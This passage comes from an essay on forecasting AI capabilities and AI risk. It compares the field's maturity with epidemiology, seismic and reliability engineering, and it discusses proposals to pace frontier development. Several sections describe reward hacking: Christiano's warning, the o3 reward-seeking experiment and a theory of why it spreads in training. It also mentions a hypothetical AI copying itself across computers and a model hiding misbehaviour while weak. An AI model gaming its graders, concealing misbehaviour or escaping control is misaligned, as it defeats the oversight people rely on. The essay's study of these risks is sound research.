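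Anyone who used either scaling laws or the old trend to forecast 2026 would have been badly wrong, though this does not refute scaling laws, which assume that training methods stay the same. The cause matters a good deal for forecasts of 2027. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the pace should soon drop. If the cause is instead AI's own contribution to research, the pace may hold or increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested on a small sample of text.

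Even a perfect forecast of loss would not predict what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports scores of 127 and 149 on a general capability index, with reinforcement learning responsible for much of the difference. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

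Measures of capability differ on whether progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. For the fourth measure, a single straight line fit best. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

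An industry-wide trend can also hide separate events at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's rate of improvement on one index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025, perhaps because each company adopted the same kind of training at a different time. A forecaster who saw two accelerations in the industry might expect a third, but both may have had the same cause, from which both companies have already benefited.

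METR's best-known trend concerns the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025, METR estimated that this "time horizon" had been doubling about every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth for recent models at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Over two years, the time horizon would grow about 11-fold at the older rate and 100-fold at the newer one.

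METR's original trend held up when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Even if the estimate of past growth is robust, the trend could still forecast poorly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so the next forecasting error may take longer to notice.

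Forecasters can improve on extrapolating a trend by asking what drives it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties growth in the time horizon to growth in computation, so that if growth in computation slows by half, growth in the time horizon does too. Its theory implies that the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, which was approximately true within two families of models, Llama and Qwen. The more important prediction, about what happens in a slowdown, can't be tested until one occurs.

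### Expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 people estimated the risks to humanity this century. Eighty were experts in subjects such as AI or biology, and 89 were "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier contests. Both groups also answered questions with nearer deadlines, which the institute scored in 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

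| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by a wider margin. The four results are closely related, so a single mistake about how fast AI would improve could explain them all. Across all the questions, including those on other subjects, the groups were about equally accurate.

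The scores did not show who was right about catastrophe. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more likely to agree with one group than the other. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so they may have underestimated the danger too. But the danger also depends on how well people control the systems, and the tournament had no short-term questions that were a good test of that.

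Experts still disagree widely. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. The same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects.

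Waiting three years would do little to test Christiano's warning unless a takeover happened. Suppose "high" means 25 percent and a sceptic says 1 percent. If no takeover happens, the odds favouring Christiano's estimate over the sceptic's are multiplied by 0.75/0.99, or about 0.76, which is a small change. His explanation is easier to test. If it is right, models should game their graders more as reinforcement learning increases, do so in unfamiliar tasks, and continue after developers try to train it out. It would count against him if independent checks found that this behaviour became rarer in real use as models grew stronger, provided the models had not become better at hiding it.

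Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view also implies predictions that others can check sooner. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The evidence will favour their view if that gap persists and organisations with access to the best models still take years to change how they work. It would count against their view if the gap closed quickly, or if a new model had large effects on employment or output within months and without much reorganisation.

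These two views conflict less than they seem to. Hospitals and companies can delay the effects of AI that depend on them adopting it, but an AI system that broke into computers and copied itself would not have to wait for them to reorganise. Slow adoption would therefore be good evidence about AI's effects on the economy, but much weaker evidence about the risk of an AI takeover.

### Predicting from causes

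Christiano's explanation is a claim about what training does to a model. If researchers understood the effects of training well enough, they could predict dangerous tendencies before they appeared, as epidemiologists predicted AIDS cases from earlier infections.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested part of the claim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). The same answer usually helps the user and scores well with the grader, so it is hard to tell which goal a model is pursuing. The researchers separated the two goals by teaching a model that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Later versions chose the behavior favored by the grader more often.

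In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A simplified example shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is useful in 100 rounds if there are 10 kinds, but in only 10 rounds if there are 100. Working out what the grader wants can be useful in all 1,000 rounds in both cases.

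This prediction is surprising, since one might expect more varied training to produce a more sensible model. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model with the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments, stating in advance how much reward-seeking they expect in each copy, and then measuring it. The framework is too recent for other researchers to have done this. The July experiment fits the framework, but it was done before the framework appeared, and a single run cannot show what more varied training would have done. So far, the evidence confirms that reward-seeking grew during one run of one model, without the safety training that a released model would normally get.

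### Quantitative risk models

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the nuclear engineers' method, is another way to reason from causes. Ziosi and colleagues find that researchers have made only limited use of such methods for advanced AI. They point to Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who propose ways to identify and analyse the risks, and Campos and colleagues (2025), who propose a complete framework for managing them. Both adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation.

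The most detailed models so far concern cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a report from SaferAI, presents nine. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do.

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each attempt an attack five times a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 20 percent, the attempts per group by half and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected loss rises to $270 million (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.7). A company can use this kind of model to estimate where a safeguard would help most. For example, cutting the success rate back to 2 percent would remove a third of the new total.

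Nuclear analysts can estimate a pump's failure rate from data on thousands of pumps, but the SaferAI risk models rely on human judgement for much of the equivalent information. Experts estimated what AI models' scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks implied for each step of a real attack, and language models acting as experts also made estimates. The risk models then combine these estimates by simulation and give uncertainty ranges. The ranges show how unsure the experts were, but could easily leave out errors the experts shared.

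Cyberattacks are common enough to test forecasts against. If researchers published a model's forecast of the number of successful attacks next year, then counted the attacks using the same definition, they could use the errors to see which of the experts' judgements to revise. This would be much harder for a pandemic started with AI's help, and harder still for loss of control, where analysts don't know whether they have listed the main paths to disaster.

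### Residual risk

In December 2025 a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer complained that no major AI laboratory had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk. The complaint appears in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by MIRI, an institute that opposes building superintelligence. The paper defines inherent risk as the likelihood and severity of harm if nobody takes precautions, and residual risk as what remains after precautions. An oil company planning a repair estimates both to see how much the repair reduces the risk and how much is left.

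The complaint is no longer quite true of common failures. Williams and colleagues give rates per 100,000 replies for misbehaviour that remained after OpenAI's safety training, though not its severity. The complaint still seems to hold for catastrophes. Anthropic has come fairly close to answering it in a report on whether its models might sabotage its work. The report judged the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe to be "very low" but not negligible. Readers can examine the argument, but "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million.

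To compare AI with other dangers, the engineer sets a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction, taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, beside a well-run refinery's limit of roughly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death. A weakness of this comparison is that the survey figure is based on opinions, whereas the refinery has failure records. The engineer acknowledges that the survey figure is for a whole field over an unspecified time, but argues that the risk would still be extraordinary if it were hundreds of times lower.

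If a company says its precautions are adequate, it is reasonable to ask how much risk it thinks is left. But a number alone could mislead people, as the military's electronics handbook did, so the company would also need to give a range, its reasoning, and some intermediate predictions that outsiders could check within a year. According to the MIRI essay, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. His colleagues could answer him because they understood the physics well enough to calculate that chance.

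## How long each field took and what set the pace

Nobody can yet defensibly estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. For a long time, nobody could say how likely a Londoner was to die of cholera or a radar set was to fail. The time it took to find out may be some guide to how long AI risk research will need. The table dates five milestones in each field. It uses British dates for epidemiology and American dates for reliability and seismic engineering, because taking each milestone from whichever country reached it first would make a field look faster than it was in any one country.

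| Milestone | Epidemiology (Britain) | Seismic engineering (US) | Reliability engineering (US) | AI risk research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazard recognised | 1831 | 1906 | 1943 | 2016 |
| First systematic records | 1837 | 1932 | 1949 | 2018 |
| First society | 1850 | 1906 | 1946 | 2024 |
| First binding standard | 1874 | 1933 | 1962 | 2025 |
| First prediction confirmed on new data | 1854 | 1971 | 1954 | 2026 (common failures only) |
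| Years from recognition to confirmation | 23 | 65 | 11 | 10 |

Cholera reached Britain in 1831. John Snow argued in 1849 that it spread through water, and confirmed this in 1854 by comparing the customers of two water companies. The binding standard is the 1874 law that required doctors to certify causes of death. For earthquakes, the period runs from the 1906 San Francisco earthquake to 1971, when instruments near Los Angeles confirmed researchers' calculations that the forces in buildings were much larger than the code assumed. For electronics, the period starts in 1943, chosen as the middle of America's war years. By 1954 engineers had evidence from military bases that improved tubes lasted longer, and the military's handbook of failure rates came into use around 1962.

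The AI dates are no firmer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The later dates mark the start of work on the AI Incident Database, the founding of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and the European Union's first reporting duties for developers of the most capable models. The 2026 entry is generous because, although OpenAI checked forecasts of its models' misbehaviour against real conversations, the forecasts were on average about as accurate as assuming that nothing would change.

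The older fields took 33 years on average to get from recognising a hazard to confirming a prediction about it. They reached the milestones in different orders. California had a compulsory earthquake code 38 years before instruments confirmed the researchers' calculations. In epidemiology, Snow had his results on cholera 20 years before doctors had to certify deaths.

### Moving the dates

Sources disagree about some of these dates, but usually by only a year or so. Reitherman's *Earthquakes That Have Initiated the Development of Earthquake Engineering* dates the first modern record of strong shaking to 1932, and the National Research Council dates it to 1933. The choice of milestone changes the dates far more. An earthquake at Yokohama in 1880 led to the Seismological Society of Japan, the world's first. Americans founded their own seismological society in 1906 and one for earthquake engineers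 in about 1948, so the date of the "first society" can vary by about 68 years depending on which one is counted.

Under a stricter standard, a prediction counts only if it includes numbers that researchers later check against new outcomes. Epidemiology met this standard in 1956, with Doll and Hill's results on smoking, and seismic engineering met it with tests of hazard maps that continued until 2024. Reliability engineering met it in about 2016, by which time American nuclear regulators had found the failure rates they used for pumps and valves generally consistent with experience. The intervals become 125, 118 and 73 years, and the average more than triples, to 105 years.

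The wait can be very short under a looser definition. The structural engineer Tachu Naito finished publishing his theory of earthquake-resistant construction in March 1923, and a great earthquake struck Tokyo that September. Reitherman recounts that Naito's large buildings held up well, while many that followed American practice were seriously damaged. In British India, a young railway engineer named S. L. Kumar designed staff houses framed with old iron rails, and published his method in 1933. Two years later, the houses survived an earthquake at Quetta that killed 20,000 people. These tests involved few buildings and no probabilities, but both engineers had published their ideas before the earthquakes.

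The starting date for AI risk research also depends on what counts as the start. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop a machine pursuing the wrong purpose. Intervals of 11, 23 and 65 years end in 1971, 1983 and 2025 if counted from his warning, and in 2027, 2039 and 2081 if counted from 2016.

Even if the dates were exact, there would be only three cases. If the interval for AI risk research came from the same distribution as the other three, it would have a 50 percent chance of falling between the shortest and the longest of them ((3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5).

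Researchers in an established field also deal with a new hazard much faster than their predecessors dealt with the field's first. American doctors described AIDS in 1981, and epidemiologists had published the back-calculation method by 1986. In 2020, forecasters were comparing weekly COVID-19 predictions with outcomes within months of the virus's discovery. How long AI risk research takes to mature therefore depends partly on how much of the problem researchers in existing sciences can take over. Criminologists can probably treat AI-assisted fraud as a new kind of fraud, but there is no established science of machines that resist control.

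### When a disaster starts a field

Disasters may set the pace, but Reitherman argues that an earthquake has led a country to establish earthquake engineering only when it did great damage, civil engineering and seismology were advanced enough to build on, and politicians were at least minimally willing to pass laws on earthquake-resistant construction.

The size of the earthquake mattered much less. At least two of the New Madrid earthquakes of 1811–12, in the Mississippi valley, were larger than the 1906 earthquake, but few people lived there. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 wrecked a capital city, and builders responded with a rule of thumb, embedding timber frames in masonry walls. Nobody could calculate the forces, because engineers had no practical way to analyse a frame and knew very little about how the ground moves in an earthquake.

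A disaster can also speed up a field by bringing people into it. Harry Wood was a mineralogist at Berkeley until 1906, when a senior colleague assigned him to study how strongly different parts of San Francisco had shaken in that year's earthquake. He later set up a network of instruments in southern California, and its consistent records led Charles Richter to devise his magnitude scale, published in 1935.

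The condition about politics fits the American case poorly. Reitherman treats the 1906 San Francisco earthquake as the founding one for the United States, yet he finds that Americans made virtually no progress on earthquake rules in the following decade. San Francisco's engineers designed for wind instead and hoped that would also protect buildings from earthquakes. California adopted statewide rules in 1933, after a much smaller earthquake. Political willingness may therefore matter more for adopting rules than for starting research.

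A good start does not guarantee continued progress either. After the Messina earthquake of 1908, Italian engineers quickly worked out a way to calculate earthquake forces. Some of these pioneers then moved into aircraft design or reinforced concrete, and little work was done for decades, until a new generation took up the subject in the 1960s.

Reitherman offers China as his own counterexample. Earthquakes there in 1920, 1927 and 1932 each killed at least 70,000 people, but none of them led to the start of earthquake engineering in the country. Then in 1954, with no recent disaster to prompt them, Chinese engineers set up a research institute in Harbin. China was adopting Soviet building rules, which included earthquake provisions, but the Soviet maps of earthquake zones did not cover China, so someone had to decide where the provisions should apply. The engineers began by mapping the strongest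 shaking on record at each place. Because the records covered some 2,000 years, much of the country seemed to need the strictest rules, which would have added 10 percent or more to the cost of construction. Much of China's early earthquake engineering therefore went into finding a better way to estimate the hazard.

An imported rule thus created the demand for research that disasters had created elsewhere. Something similar could happen with AI, since the European Union now requires developers to assess risks that nobody knows how to estimate well. But the Soviet rules drew on decades of other countries' experience with earthquakes, and no country has comparable experience with loss of control over AI.

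### Paying customers and permanent registers

The US armed forces set much of the pace in reliability engineering. They bought and used the electronics and suffered when the equipment failed, so they had good reason to pay for better equipment and could write their demands into contracts. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* describes the military advisory group's 1957 report as foundational. That report came only 14 years after the middle of the Second World War. Peter and colleagues credit the Cold War and the space race with making reliability prediction a full-blown profession by the 1960s.

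Epidemiologists got their most important records from a government that collected them largely for other reasons. England registered births, marriages and deaths partly so that people could prove their age, descent and right to property. Such systems take a long time to build. In the United States, the last state joined the national registration area 53 years after the first ones. But because nobody had designed the registers around a single disease, epidemiologists could use them to study unforeseen hazards. In the 1950s, for example, Doll and Hill used the system England had started in 1837 to trace the deaths of smokers.

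Military money produced results faster, though the military also used its contracts to keep a bad prediction method in use for decades. Earthquake engineers in the United States had neither a rich customer nor a permanent register for most of the early twentieth century. The federal government paid for almost no earthquake research, and Wood relied on the Carnegie Institution, a private foundation, to fund his instruments. This probably explains much of the 26-year wait for useful records of strong shaking. Engineers later learned how structures vibrate and yield from wartime research on explosions.

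Businesses that use AI share some of the Navy's motives for reducing everyday errors. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be their customers, so research on catastrophes depends more on funding from governments, donors and AI developers.

### The case for decades

People who expect AI risk research to take decades can make four claims, each open to challenge: the older fields took decades, AI researchers will not gather evidence much faster, their findings will go out of date sooner, and the worst accidents would do too much harm for researchers to rely on learning from them.

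The older fields took decades, at least on most choices of dates, but we know their histories because they succeeded. Fields that remain immature after a century are missing from the table, so its intervals are probably too short for young fields in general. Suppose every young field has a 2 percent chance of maturing in any given year. The average wait is then 50 years, but after 60 years about 70 percent of the fields would have matured, and those would have taken only about 25 years on average. Forecasting the dates of earthquakes is one of the missing cases, since seismologists had no reliable method before Parkfield and still have none. But a problem that researchers solve in three years seldom becomes a field with a history, so the table may also be missing quick successes, which would make its intervals too long.

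AI researchers can collect data faster than these fields did. ARINC needed 18 months to gather about 45,000 vacuum tubes, while a developer with hundreds of millions of users can log that many conversations in about a minute. Developers can also run the same model again under slightly different conditions, which nobody can do with an earthquake. This should greatly shorten the wait for enough data on common failures.

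It helps much less with catastrophes, because a record without any provides little evidence about their yearly rate until it covers many years. If ten years passed without one, the 95 percent upper limit on a constant yearly risk would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), however many conversations people had in those years. To do better, researchers would have to estimate the probability of each step that leads to a catastrophe, as nuclear engineers do, and have some reason to believe they had found the main steps.

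Evidence about a changing technology also goes out of date. The military's electronics handbook took five to eight years to cover a new device, and in that time the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled roughly every two years, grew about 6- to 16-fold. Peter and colleagues add that phones and computers now stay on the market for only two to five years, which leaves little time to collect failure data and build a model from them. The problem is worse for AI, where the length of task that models can complete grows tenfold in a year, on METR's recent estimate. A finding that takes a year to establish therefore describes models that could manage only much shorter tasks than the latest ones can.

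The delay was worst for the handbook because its method needed new failure rates for each kind of device. Engineers who studied how heat or vibration breaks a part could apply what they learned to new devices. According to a 1993 comparison that Peter and colleagues reprint, thirty years of this research produced models for the main ways that electronics fail. AI researchers could make similar progress if they found causes of failure that persist from one model to the next, such as training that rewards a model for pleasing its grader. However, developers can change how they train a model within months, whereas solder obeys the same physics in every product, so it is unclear how many causes of AI failure will persist.

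The claim about accidents is the hardest to answer. Californians rebuilt after the earthquakes of 1906, 1933 and 1971, and engineers could study the damage before the next one. If an AI system took control permanently, nobody would be in a position to use the plentiful evidence of what had gone wrong. Even if smaller failures come first, as optimists can argue they probably will, they are a useful warning only if they have the same causes as the large one. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse, 18 months before Three Mile Island, was a smaller failure of this kind. A model that behaved well only while it was too weak to get away with misbehaving might provide no such warning.

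The case that AI risk research will take decades to mature is therefore weak for everyday failures, which researchers may learn to predict within a few years. It is stronger for catastrophes, mainly because there are no outcomes to check an estimate against, and that could remain true for much longer than a few decades. The dates in the table add little to the case for catastrophes.

### AI as a safety researcher

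AI might do much of the research. AI companies plan to use it to speed up safety research, though *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls their plans "nebulous".

An AI agent is likely to be most useful when researchers can measure a failure, because it can then try a method, check the score and try again. Deciding which research is worth doing is harder to automate, because a proposal has no such score and experts in a field without settled criteria may disagree about it. This also makes a model's judgement hard to test. If a model were asked to pick the better proposal in each of 100 pairs and agreed with experts on 60, the 95 percent interval for its agreement rate would run from about 50 to 70 percent, so it might be hardly better than chance.

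Partial automation speeds up a whole project less than one might hope. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose half of safety research consists of experiments with a clear score, and AI makes these ten times faster. The other half consists of choosing questions, judging results and waiting for outcomes, and takes as long as before. Research overall then becomes only 1.8 times as fast, so ten years of work takes five and a half. Even instant experiments would only double the speed. If 90 percent of the work had a clear score, the same AI would make research 5.3 times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how far researchers can turn vague worries into things they can measure.

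AI speeds up the development of stronger models too, so safety researchers could work much faster and still fall behind. People also have to check what automated researchers produce. An agent that has learned to get high marks from its grader may find methods that improve scores without making models safer in use.

### Buying time

The other way to help research keep up is to slow the hazard down. Earthquake engineers have never been able to do this, but epidemiologists can delay an epidemic with quarantine. Countries that kept COVID-19 out for long enough, starting in 2020, could vaccinate most people before they were exposed to the virus.

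In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to do something similar. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories do not call for an immediate slowdown, but they want the option to buy time because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Stan (2026) reported the letter on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it later reached 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

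In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. His November essay outlines a law to enforce this. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

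Anthropic has taken some smaller steps on its own. It has delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving later ones.

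The effect of a waiting period depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a company develops a new generation every 180 days and cannot start on the next until the wait is over. A 90-day wait gives safety researchers 50 percent more time per generation, a 60-day wait gives them 33 percent more, and a 14-day wait gives them 8 percent more. If dangerous models were six generations away, the 90-day wait would extend the time available from three years to four and a half. The real gain would be smaller, because the company's staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

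Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He first read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days over the six further generations he assumes for the sake of argument.

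Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then he would go as slowly as he could without losing.

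David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects to the regulation itself. VandeHei and Allen report that he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models. But the rules would then not cover smaller models that people can download and modify, which also worry some safety advocates.

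*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had already asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's delay is evidence that they don't need it. But Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that waits alone gives that time to its competitors. This is a good reason for a common rule, if it also binds the most important competitors, some of whom are in China.

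Reitherman's condition about politics may be the hardest to meet. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found a voluntary accord among the companies but no new laws. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders.

Researchers would also have to use the extra time well. Californians had 27 years between the earthquakes of 1906 and 1933, but nobody installed instruments that could record strong shaking for the first 26. A wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough to repeat an evaluation. It is also long enough to compare a company's forecasts for its previous model with what happened in use, if the company has kept the records and lets outsiders see them. It is too short to learn much about failures that happen once in several years.
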